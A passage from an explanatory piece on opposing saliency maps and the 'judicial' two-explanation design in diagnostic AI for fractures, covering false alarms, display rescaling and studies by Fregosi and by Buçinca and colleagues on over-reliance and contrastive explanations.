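The opposing map can also mark something in a healthy patient. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the AI clears 100 patients, ten of whom have a fracture. The doctor finds a suspicious line under the opposing map in eight of the ten fractures and in 18 of the 90 healthy spines. A suspicious line then raises the chance of a fracture from 10% to 8 in 26, or 31%. That would justify a CT scan for many patients, but a doctor who took the map as proof of a fracture would be wrong in 18 of those 26 cases.

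False alarms are harder to catch this way. If the AI mistakes an overlapping shadow for a break, the fracture map marks the shadow and the other map marks healthy-looking bone nearby. Neither shows that the shadow is harmless. If both maps come from one model, neither will mark a sign that the model never learned to recognise. Opposing maps might work better for choosing between two diseases that each have a visible sign.

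The display can also exaggerate the disagreement, because rescaling each map separately can make weak evidence against a fracture look as strong as the evidence for it. The doctor has no recommendation to correct this impression, and she loses useful information if the AI is more accurate than she is, as may be the case if she is a resident. Fregosi predicts that doctors will be more accurate with a single recommendation, though perhaps less confident. She also cites a study by her group in which misleading explanations made decisions worse even when the AI's advice was right. The same risk may apply to the judicial design, because one of its two explanations always supports a wrong answer.

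Learning to weigh alternatives may have a longer-term benefit. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tested 628 people and found that contrasting explanations improved their independent decision-making skills more than one-sided explanations did, without reducing accuracy. This could matter a good deal for residents, but the experiment did not involve diagnostic maps.

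It is not yet known whether two maps are better than one, or whether they reduce over-reliance. *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI* (Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, 2025) describes a study that compares the judicial design with a single recommendation among medical students and clinicians, but its explanations are written, so it will not test maps. Each participant diagnoses five cases with a single recommendation and then five with two competing diagnoses, always in that order, so practice could favour the judicial design. The single recommendation is right 80% of the time, so each participant has only one wrong recommendation to catch.
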